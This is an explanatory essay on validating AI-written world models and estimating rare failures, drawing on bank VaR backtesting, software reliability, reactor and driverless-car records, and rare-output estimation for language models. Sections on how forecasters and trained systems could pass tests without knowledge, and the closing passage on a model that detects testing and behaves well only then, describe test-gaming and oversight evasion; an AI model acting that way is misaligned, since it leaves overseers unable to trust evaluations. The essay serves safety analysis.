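A world model can also claim a worst-case bound, for example that the line never exceeds 80°C if the current stays below a stated level and the wind above a stated speed. One reading of 81°C under those conditions refutes the claim. The operator does not need zones or binomial probabilities to judge this, but does need to be confident that the thermometer was working. The consequence cannot be graded by zone either, because a proof that relies on a false premise proves nothing. The operator has to withdraw the bound until someone finds the fault.

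A record with no breaches is much weaker evidence than a breach. It cannot confirm that something never happens, and for rare harms the number of hours of observation needed soon becomes impractical. A temperature bound of 1,000°C would also never be breached, but it would be useless, much as a bank can get a perfect backtest by hugely overstating its VaR.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the case between certainty and ignorance. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, and a system provably meets the specification for n steps according to that model, then it meets the specification in reality with a probability of at least

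(1 − ε)^n

With ε at 0.1% an hour, the guarantee is 97.6% for a day, 77.9% for 250 hours and 0.016% for a year. Small errors in the model therefore limit how far ahead a proof is useful. One suggestion is to deploy a system for a limited period and then verify it again. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is also one of the few ways to get evidence about ε, which the formula requires.

### How good are AI-written world models?

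In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn written descriptions of nine simple games into formal world models. Each world model had to list the players, states and actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and what each player could observe. Each language model made three attempts per game, for a total of 135 world models. The researchers had written a reference model for every game.

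A mechanical audit checked whether each model ran and was consistent, for instance whether its probabilities added up to one. Of the 135 models, 134 passed, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly. The researchers compared the first three moves of each game, ignoring differences in names and order. They measured how much of the reference a model reproduced and how much of the model's own structure the reference supported, and combined the two into an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and averaged 0.366.

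| Language model | Exact matches out of 27 | Share of reference reproduced | Share of own structure supported | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 31% | 14% | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 33% | 27% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 56% | 49% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 53% | 45% | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6 | 43% | 41% | 0.41 |

All 27 world models written by Claude Opus 5 passed the audit, but they had the lowest scores because they contained so much extra structure. In one game, Claude added bid levels that the instructions had ruled out, which produced a model with 101 states. Any plan based on that model would solve a different problem from the one described.

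These figures are not error rates, because a mismatch can be a valid alternative. Djaffal and colleagues point out that one description may allow several reasonable models, and their score penalises a model for being more detailed than the reference. Agreement varied more between games than between language models, which suggests that some descriptions were ambiguous. But the same language model also gave different answers to the same request, and only four of the 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference on all three attempts. The Basel Committee saw a similar spread in 1994, when fifteen banks estimated the risk of one portfolio.

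The researchers also used 11 open-ended situations involving scarce resources or conflicting interests. In these, four of the five language models tended to leave out expected structure rather than add to it. A missing action or participant is a particular problem for safety because the verifier cannot check for a harm that the world model doesn't contain.

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, tested a stricter set of automatic checks on programs written by language models. A program had to run without breaking declared rules, such as a stock level never falling below zero, and a second language model could also criticise it. When a small, weak language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted all of them, but none was right in every case. In three small simulated worlds, accepted programs predicted all 24 test sequences of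 20 steps exactly, while a language model that predicted each step directly completed none without an error. Fixed code may therefore predict more reliably than the language model itself, provided the code describes the right rules. These favourable results need independent confirmation, because several of the paper's authors work at Quome and the experiments use the group's own software.

Mechanical checks resemble the requirements for how a bank runs its risk model, which a bank can meet and still have a VaR that is too low. Comparison with a reference is closer to the profit and loss attribution test, which checks a risk model against a second calculation. Outside an experiment there is usually no reference, so real outcomes matter more.

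### Keeping a ledger of predictions

*DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for robots that works much like a backtest. When a robot plans to rely on a prediction, such as where an object will end up after a push, the system stores the prediction and the rule for judging it. After the robot acts, the system uses the robot's sensor readings to check whether the prediction was right. It keeps a success rate for each type of situation and each prediction length. If the rate is too low, the robot must look again or test the object before relying on a similar prediction.

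The rule for judging predictions mattered in the robot arm experiments because the final position of a pushed object varied by about 3.4 cm by chance. With a tolerance of 2.5 cm, even an accurate model would fail about half the time. The system also discards an outcome if it can't tell the model's error from a sensor error, and reports how often it does so. This is reasonable, but it needs outside scrutiny for the same reason that a bank's requests to disregard exceptions do.

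Li and colleagues tested the ledger on a simulated drone whose world model had little training data. A drone that relied on every prediction acted on about 50 wrong ones in 20 flights, while one using the ledger acted on about 19. Both reached the goal in 68% of flights. Some of the improvement comes from relying on fewer predictions, so the researchers also compared the ledger with refusing predictions at random at the same rate. In a new set of simulations with a robot arm, the share of predictions that failed was 4.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with random refusal. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the difference was 0.3 points and could have been due to chance.

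The trials on a real robot arm were less encouraging. The arm completed 18 of 21 tasks with the ledger, 20 of 21 when it relied on every prediction, and all 21 with random refusals. Part of the problem was a badly designed test movement. After the researchers corrected it, the arm completed all 11 remaining tasks with the ledger. The samples are too small to show whether the ledger helps on real hardware.

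One trial shows how a good record can delay the response. All 52 of the arm's earlier predictions for cylinders had been correct, and the system refused only when the success rate fell below 81.6%. After one more success, the next twelve predictions failed. This lowered the rate to 53 out of 65, or 81.5%, and the system refused with one action left in the attempt. With ten times as many past successes, a refusal would have taken 120 failures in a row. The Basel window limits this effect by dropping results after 250 days.

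### Past outcomes in the training data

The ledger scores only predictions about events that haven't happened yet. Testing a new world model on past events would provide thousands of results at once, but the language model that wrote it may have seen those results during training. If its training data included last year's weather reports and grid records, it could write a program that fits last year very well and next year badly. Telling the language model to ignore what happened after a certain date would not remove the information.

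Leakage can also happen through repeated attempts, even if the training data contained nothing relevant. A model with 96% coverage stays in the green zone only 2.7% of the time. If an AI system writes 100 such models and tests them on the same 250 past hours, the chance that at least one is green would be 94% if their results were independent. Their results are related because they share the same test hours, so the real chance is lower, but testing more models still raises it. If the developer keeps only a model that tested green, it will still average ten exceptions over the next 250 hours.

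Forecasts recorded before the outcome is known avoid both problems, but a new model then starts with no track record. The operator can run it alongside the old one for a few weeks and score its forecasts without acting on them.

### When actions change the outcome

If a model forecasts that a line will reach 85°C and the operator reduces the current, the line may reach only 65°C, and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Banks can partly solve this problem with hypothetical profit and loss, because they know the day's market prices whatever their traders did, and one bank's trades usually have little effect on those prices. The operator has no temperature reading for a current that the line never carried, so it can score only the forecast for the plan it followed.

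Li and colleagues dealt with this by sometimes acting on predictions that their system would have refused. In simulated navigation, 31% to 34% of these predictions failed, compared with 17% to 21% of those it allowed, so the system tended to refuse the less reliable predictions. This method works where a failure wastes a few seconds of a simulated robot's time, but an operator can't overheat a real power line to check whether a warning was justified.

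Choosing between plans creates a further problem. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how an optimiser can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the AI system can choose between ten plans that would all heat the line equally. The model's errors for the plans are independent, and each forecast has a 1% chance of an exception. If the system always picks the plan with the lowest forecast temperature, it picks the one with the largest error in the dangerous direction, and the chance of an exception rises to 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. A model that had a good record while human operators chose the plans could therefore fail badly once an AI system started choosing them.

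A backtest of the chosen plans would detect this quickly, with about 24 exceptions in 250 hours, but a test on plans picked at random would miss it. The problem is worse if an attacker can influence the choice, because average accuracy is little protection against someone looking for the exceptions. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) found in *False Prophets* that world models predicting a computer's text output make errors that can lead an agent to approve harmful actions, and that some of these errors are hard to eliminate.

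People also react to AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a million safe miles. Its record may stop being a good guide to its safety if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

### Each revision restarts the record

A bank may change its risk model a few times a year. An AI system could rewrite its world model every night, so 250 hourly forecasts would come from eleven different programs, none with a long enough record to judge. Delgrange notes that current estimates of a learned model's reliability often assume that the data stay the same, and go out of date as the agent's behaviour changes.

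One answer is to score the system that writes the models. The Basel count works this way, since a bank's old exceptions still count after it repairs its model. This is a little unfair after a real improvement, but without such a rule an AI system could clear a bad record by making a trivial change. The e-backtest also suits frequent revisions because it tests whether the forecasts were right as submitted, so evidence can build up across different programs.

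However, the writer's track record is only indirect evidence about today's program. A long run of good models doesn't rule out a serious mistake in the next one, especially if the conditions are new.

### Passing a test without knowledge

A forecaster who knows nothing about power lines can pass the exception count by giving an upper limit of 1,000°C in a randomly chosen 99% of hours and –100°C in the other 1%. Exceptions then occur in 1% of hours, independently of one another, so the model passes both Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests. But the model is dangerous, because the verifier would approve any plan in the hours with the –100°C limit.

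A scoring rule exposes this trick. Under the VaR penalty described earlier, an accurate model with a central forecast of 62°C and a standard deviation of 4°C has an average penalty of about 73, while the random forecaster's is above 1,000. Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen score can also be gamed, since one based on the gap between a forecast probability and the outcome can reward a model that always stays near 50%.

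A rain forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast value. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster can come as close to this as desired without any knowledge of the weather, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts partly at random based on past errors. An opponent who could see each forecast in advance would defeat the forecaster by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and stay dry otherwise. If the forecaster picks at random between values just above and just below 50%, the opponent can't tell in advance which side the forecast will be on.

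*The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result from calibration to a much larger class of tests. Suppose a test uses a finite record of forecasts and outcomes, and an accurate forecaster passes it at least 95% of the time. Sandroni treats the test as a game against an opponent who chooses the probabilities of the outcomes. A forecaster who knew those probabilities could report them and pass at least 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, a forecaster who doesn't know them can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever the outcomes, by choosing at random from a suitable mix of forecasts.

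Later work avoided this problem, but only under certain conditions. *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2006) showed that better tests exist if the forecaster must submit a complete theory at the start and the record is infinitely long. An AI-written program could serve as such a theory, because it gives probabilities for situations that haven't yet occurred, but no real record is infinite. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) presented tests that the ignorant strategy could pass only with an unrealistic amount of computation.

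The most practical reply is to compare forecasters. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) and *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) show that an ignorant forecaster has much more difficulty passing a test when an informed one is forecasting the same events. An operator could therefore score the AI-written model against a simple physical formula and a model from a different source. This helps only if the models are independent. Wang and colleagues make the same point about using one world model to evaluate another system, because shared training data can lead both to make the same mistake.

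These theorems are about what a determined forecaster could do, and they don't imply that an ordinary AI-written model passes the test by trickery. They matter more if developers train the system directly to pass the test, since training could find a way to game it without anyone intending that.

### The specification, and the human review of models

A perfect world model can still lead to a bad result. Suppose the AI system keeps the line below 80°C by cutting off the electricity to a hospital. The model forecasts the temperature correctly, the line meets the specification and there is no exception. The specification omits the hospital, and more temperature data would never reveal that omission.

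Dalrymple and colleagues discuss at length how hard it is to state a safety goal precisely. A word such as "harm" has borderline cases, and whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. Developers often use a measurable substitute, which may work in ordinary situations but fail when a powerful system optimises for it. The researchers argue that most approaches to AI safety need a precise statement of the goal and face the same difficulty. They also suggest that AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases in which two versions disagree. People would still have to choose between the versions.

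Bank regulators also ask for more than a comparison with outcomes. In April 2026 the three American banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which covered many kinds of model besides VaR. Under the 2011 guidance, the main elements of validation were checking whether a model's design is sound, how it performs in continuing use, and how its results compare with outcomes. Backtesting is part of the third element. The new guidance keeps all three, according to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*.

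According to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2026), the agencies expect a bank to develop each model for its intended use, validate and monitor it, and define who is responsible for it. People with enough knowledge and independence should challenge the model throughout its life. Scrutiny should depend on how much the bank's decisions rely on the model. Banks should also examine models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier won't reveal exactly how they work. Much of this would suit an AI-written world model. Someone who reads the program can notice a missing hospital, or a bid level that the rules exclude, before any outcome is known.

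But the agencies left generative and agentic AI models out of the guidance because these are new and changing quickly. Other kinds of AI model remain covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It is less clear whether the guidance covers an ordinary program written by a language model. A statistical risk model would presumably still count as a model whoever wrote it. A fixed simulation might not, because the definition now excludes deterministic, rule-based processes, according to the accounting firm KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). If a language model wrote a deterministic world model for a bank, both the language model and the program might therefore fall outside the guidance.

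The agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to cover such tools. The guidance is not enforceable, and failure to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies promised to soon ask for public comment on how banks should manage the risks of AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

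## Where rare events defeat the comparison

An accurate 99% model produces only two or three exceptions a year, which is barely enough for a supervisor to judge it. The most serious harms should be far rarer. As the stated rate falls, the record needed to check it grows in inverse proportion and soon takes longer to collect than any bank, regulator or operator can wait.

### How many trials a rare event needs

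Suppose an event has probability p in each trial and has not happened in n independent trials. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that still gives the record a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound on the event rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a bank has no exceptions in n days, the 95% upper bound on its exception rate is about 3/n, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996). For 250 days the bound is 1.2%, so even a year without exceptions does not establish 99% coverage. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 days, or 12 years, without an exception, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million trials without one.

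Checking a stated rate takes longer than bounding it, because an accurate model also produces some events. If the stated rate implies ten events, the count from an accurate model approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten, and it reaches at least 16 events 4.9% of the time. A model whose true rate is double the stated one produces at least 16 events 84% of the time. With five expected events, a cut-off of ten would flag 3.2% of accurate models and catch only 54% of models with double the stated rate.

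The test therefore needs about ten expected events, however rare the event is, so the number of trials needed is about ten divided by the stated rate. Larger errors take far fewer trials to detect. If the true rate is ten times the stated one, the test needs only enough trials to expect 0.35 events at the stated rate. Rejecting the model at two or more events would then flag an accurate model 4.9% of the time and the bad one 86% of the time.

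| Stated rate | Clean trials needed to support it | Trials needed to tell it from double | Trials needed to tell it from ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,000 | 350 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100,000 | 3,500 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 10 million | 350,000 |

At 250 trading days a year, the 1,000 days in the first row take four years to collect, and the 10,000 in the second take 40. The power line gets one forecast an hour, so ten million trials would take more than 1,100 years. Even the 350,000 needed to detect a tenfold error would take 40 years.

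### The one-in-a-thousand-year loss

The Basel Committee's formula for credit risk capital is meant to cover a bank's losses over one year with 99.9% probability. An accurate model of that kind should fail once in 1,000 years, so a supervisor would need 10,000 years of one bank's results to distinguish it from a model that fails twice as often.

After 30 years without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10% a year, a hundred times the stated rate. If the true rate were 1% a year, ten times the stated rate, the bank would have a 74% chance of going 30 years without a failure.

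Pooling many banks adds less evidence than the number of bank-years implies, because a deep recession hits all the banks at once. Observing 100 banks for 30 years gives 3,000 bank-years, the number of clean trials in the table. But if failures at any two banks in the same year have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for pooled desks reduces these to about 275 independent bank-years, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.1%. The record may also omit banks that failed, which would make failures look rarer than they were.

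### Software, cars and reactors

Engineers met the same limit when computers took over critical functions in aircraft and trains. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for civil aircraft. They did not think the number unreasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. They asked how anyone could know that a system met it.

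They considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but a 95% chance of surviving only the next 53. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. An observer can reach the same confidence sooner only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, and that belief would need its own evidence.

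Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less. In one command and control system Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up early, so those that remain are rare and slow to find. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

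Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. Reliably distinguishing this system from one ten times worse would require three failures, which would take 342 years on average.

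The same calculation allows an exception when a system acts rarely and its tests run quickly, because a laboratory can then reproduce centuries of operation in much less time. Butler and Finelli estimate that a system receiving one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second, compared with more than a million years for one that receives ten inputs a second in normal use. They set this case aside because real-time control systems are rarely so slow. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. He accepts that measurement is unlikely to be practical in every case.

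Regulators mostly responded by approving the development process instead of the failure rate. The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical requirement for software errors, because no method gave results that regulators could trust. According to *Design for Validation*, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly for the most critical systems, even though the standard notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

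The same question came up with self-driving cars. American roads have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule a fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. Showing that it is 20% safer than human drivers would take more than ten billion miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that developers would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years to drive. According to GlobalSpec, the most any developer had logged by then was about 1.3 million miles.

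Driverless fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be three per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Human drivers cause roughly 80 injuries in the same distance, so 100 million miles are enough to test whether a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, but far too few to test whether it kills fewer.

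Nuclear reactors have a longer record. Engineers estimate the chance of severe core damage by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and a common safety target for existing plants is one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the world's power reactors would have had about two such accidents in their roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. Leaving aside smaller melts at early plants, five reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

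If the five events were independent, a fleet that met the target would have had about a 5% chance of five or more. If the three reactors at Fukushima count as one event, because a single tsunami disabled them, the chance of three or more events is 32%. The same record is strong evidence against a fleet average of one in 100,000 reactor-years, which would give only about a 1 in 900 chance of three or more events. But reactors differ widely in design, so these figures can't be used to tell whether the estimate for a particular plant is right.

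### Do many copies of an AI system supply the missing trials?

A popular AI system collects observations much faster than a reactor or an aircraft. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), language models answer billions of queries a day, while the test sets used to evaluate them typically contain hundreds to thousands. At a billion queries a day, a failure with a probability of one in a million happens about 1,000 times a day. Even at a stated rate of one in a billion, we would expect ten failures in ten days.

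However, the operator has to recognise the failures. If an automatic monitor caught every real failure but also flagged 0.1% of harmless answers, it would flag a million harmless answers a day along with the 1,000 real failures. Reviewers would have to read about 1,000 flagged answers to find each real failure. A bank doesn't have this problem because it can compare each loss directly with the VaR.

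Copies of one system also share its faults. Suppose copies of the same AI system run 1,000 power lines. If exceptions on any two lines in the same hour have a correlation of 0.01, then by the formula for pooled desks the 1,000 lines provide as much information as 91 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to just under ten. Adding more lines would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent lines can never exceed one divided by the correlation, which here is ten.

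Systems tend to fail together even when different people write them separately. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

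Suppose 90% of inputs never cause a failure, and each of two programs fails on 1% of the rest, or 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in a million. If their failures are independent only within the remaining 10%, both fail on 1% × 1% of those inputs, or one in 100,000 overall, which is ten times as often. In the extreme case, two copies of the same deterministic program fail on exactly the same inputs.

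A test can miss this dependence for a long time. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two of them would fail simultaneously about three times in ten billion hours. If the true rate were one in ten million hours, more than 300 times higher, engineers could test the system for 100 years and still have a 92% chance of seeing no simultaneous failure.

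Developers can collect a billion observations only after release, which is too late if a single failure would be catastrophic. They therefore need a way to learn about rare events from records that don't contain them.

### Near misses

One way to estimate how often a rare disaster happens is to count a milder, more frequent event and multiply by the share of those events that become disasters. This is the reasoning behind judging driverless cars on injuries and studying reactor incidents in which only some safety systems failed.

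The weak point is the multiplier, the share of near misses that end in disaster. Suppose an industry has recorded 3,000 near misses and three disasters, so the share is about one in 1,000. With only three disasters, the 95% range for that share runs from about one in 4,800 to one in 340, a factor of 14. Recording another million near misses at a new plant would give a very precise estimate of its near-miss rate but would not narrow that range.

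The ratio of injuries to deaths may also differ for a new kind of system. Human drivers cause about 70 injuries for every death, but a driverless car makes different mistakes. It might almost never bump into the car ahead, yet still fail badly when a lorry lies across the road. Its injury count would then fall much further than its death count, and applying the human ratio would underestimate its deaths.

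Some disasters have no near misses. For example, a bank can collect small, regular payments from a company for years, until the day the company defaults.

### Checking the parts

Even when a system fails too rarely to test, its parts may produce data every day. A bank cannot observe losses that occur once in a thousand years, but if it has 10,000 loans with a predicted annual default rate of 1%, it expects 100 defaults a year, which is enough to test the prediction. Over several years, it can check the predicted rate for each class of borrower.

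The loss in a terrible year depends on something else, namely how strongly borrowers fail together. In the standard formula for a large loan portfolio, the default rate in the worst year in 1,000 is

Φ[ (Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ) ]

where p is the average default rate, ρ measures how closely the borrowers' fortunes move together, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 1% and ρ at 0.12, 9.0% of the loans default in that year. With ρ at 0.24, 17.6% do. The average default rate is 1% in both cases, so a check on the average finds nothing wrong, and the bank with the wrong correlation holds only about half the capital it needs.

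Engineers have the same difficulty with parts that are meant to back each other up. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a model of how the parts combine usually comes from the design, so it leaves out whatever the designers overlooked. Butler and Finelli show that the chance of two parts failing together enters the formula for the whole system directly, without being multiplied by anything small. If the system must fail less than once in a billion hours, any two parts whose joint failure would bring it down must also fail together less than once in a billion hours, and engineers can no more measure that rate by testing than they can the system's.

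A mathematical proof can remove some doubts without any trials, but it is only as good as the description of the world it relies on, and Littlewood and Strigini note that proofs can also contain errors. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that nobody collected figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. A developer who relies on a verifier could keep such a count, much as a bank counts its exceptions.

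### Extrapolating from the worst days

Statisticians can also fit a curve to the largest losses in the record and extend it to losses larger than any recorded. Extreme value theory justifies this by showing that, under fairly general conditions, the tails of very different distributions approach a small family of shapes. For many financial returns, the tail roughly follows a power law, in which a loss x times as large is x^a times less frequent. The 99.9% VaR is then the 99% VaR multiplied by 10^(1/a).

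The fat-tailed version of the example portfolio uses Student's t with three degrees of freedom and has a 99% VaR of $26.2 million. The exponent a for this distribution is 3, so the 99.9% VaR should be 2.15 times as large, or $56.5 million. The true figure is $59.0 million, so the extrapolation is very good for a loss that occurs once in four years.

But the bank doesn't know that a is 3. If it estimates the exponent from the 25 worst days in four years, the usual method has a standard error of 0.6, which gives a 95% range from about 1.8 to 4.2. Across that range, the estimated 99.9% VaR runs from $45 million to $94 million. The range of estimates widens further into the tail, and a once-in-a-thousand-years loss lies far beyond the 99.9% level.

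The method also assumes that extreme bad days have the same causes as ordinary ones, only stronger. A bank cannot use past losses from share price movements to estimate what it would lose if an exchange closed for a month.

### Simulation

A simulator can run millions of trials in an afternoon, and it can produce rare conditions often. The operator of the power line could test the AI system on 100,000 simulated heatwaves, more than any real grid will ever experience.

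Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that much faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible, which it had not been 20 years earlier. Even with such testing, the simulated environment may be wrong, or the program that judges the results may not recognise a failure. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that their simulator leaves out a condition under which the system would fail once in 1,000 hours. That possibility alone adds one failure per 100,000 hours to the expected failure rate, and no number of failure-free simulated hours will reduce it.

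The simulator is also a world model and needs testing against outcomes in the conditions where they are scarce. If the same AI system wrote the simulator and the model under test, the two may share blind spots.

### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

Software is easier to test than reactors or financial markets, because testers can run it on any input, as often as they like, and look inside while it runs. Several research groups have used this access to estimate how often language models produce outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

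The usual technique is importance sampling. Testers draw inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weight each result to correct for the change. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million under normal use and one in ten under the new distribution. Each appearance then gets a weight of 1/100,000. If 50 of 500 samples produce the output, the estimate is 50/500 × 1/100,000, or one in a million, using 500 samples instead of several million.

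Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimation methods on three small language models. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities of outputs, and chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the outputs even once. Importance sampling gave the best estimates on average.

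*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the idea to harmful answers. The method changes a model's internal activations to create less safe versions that give harmful answers more often, samples from those versions and corrects the result. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples from the original model would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

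Both methods depend on finding examples. Wu and Hilton describe a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives that output's probability. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), one method of searching for inputs often finds none for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero, which is the most dangerous error in a safety test.

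Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no examples of the rare event. It records the model's final internal state for each input, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. With 65,536 runs, this gives more than four billion combinations. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts often aren't. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* finds that the resulting error appears mainly as overestimates for rare events.

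How to score such estimates is a question in itself, because an error of a factor of ten hardly shows in a squared error when the probability is one in a million. Wu and Hilton used a penalty that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This asymmetry suits a safety test, where an underestimate can let a real failure through while an overestimate mostly wastes effort.

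Jones and colleagues estimated rare failures by extrapolation. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even if it refused when asked once. They found that the highest probability in a set of queries, P, rises with the number of queries, and that −ln P shrinks by about the same proportion each time that number grows tenfold.

Suppose the best of 100 queries has a probability P of one in a million of getting a harmful answer, and for the best of 1,000, P is one in 10,000. Then −ln P falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. Applying the same factor again gives the forecasts below.

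| Queries | −ln P | Highest chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The last figure is sensitive to small errors in the factor. It would be about 14% if the factor were 0.60 instead of 0.67, and about 2% if the factor were 0.75.

Jones and colleagues fitted their line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for forecasting the worst query, the average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that a minority of forecasts were very wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method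 that fitted the whole distribution instead of its tail.

The comparison is effectively a backtest, but it covers only increases of up to three orders of magnitude, because larger ones would have cost too much. It also draws the test queries and later queries from the same distribution. In practice, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, attackers adapt their queries to the model, and users use it in new ways. Butler and Finelli had warned about this kind of extrapolation, because a method that works for moderate failure rates can't be shown to work for extremely low ones.

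The estimated rate of a rare event can depend heavily on the assumed distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 language models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially between models and with the assumed distribution of prompts. An estimate of one failure per billion prompts no longer holds once someone publishes a prompt that triggers the failure and thousands of people use it.

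### A model that is right on every ordinary day

Suppose a bank's portfolio behaves like the $10 million example, except that on one day in 10,000 it loses $2 billion. The bank's model omits this loss, but its 99% VaR of $23.3 million is still almost exactly right, so exceptions occur at random and at the expected rate. Even the true expected shortfall is only about $31 million, because the $2 billion loss occurs on so few of the worst 2.5% of days.

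The chance of a year without the loss is 97.5%, and of ten years without it 78%. Until the loss occurs, every test described so far gives this model the same result as a model of a portfolio with no hidden loss, because the two portfolios produce the same data. A supervisor who starts with a 50% probability of a hidden loss should lower it to 49.4% after one clean year and to 44% after ten.

More sensitive tests would not help, because ordinary days carry almost no information about rare events. A supervisor could learn more by reading the list of positions and asking what would happen to each if a counterparty failed or a currency peg broke.

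The problem is worse if the system can detect that it is being tested. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that uses clues to detect whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. It never fails in tests, however many trials are run, and the 3/n rule bounds its failure rate only under test conditions. They suggest constructing a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some small probability to anything the model might meet in use, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic output over that distribution. This would require methods that work without finding an input that triggers the failure, and so far those methods are weaker.

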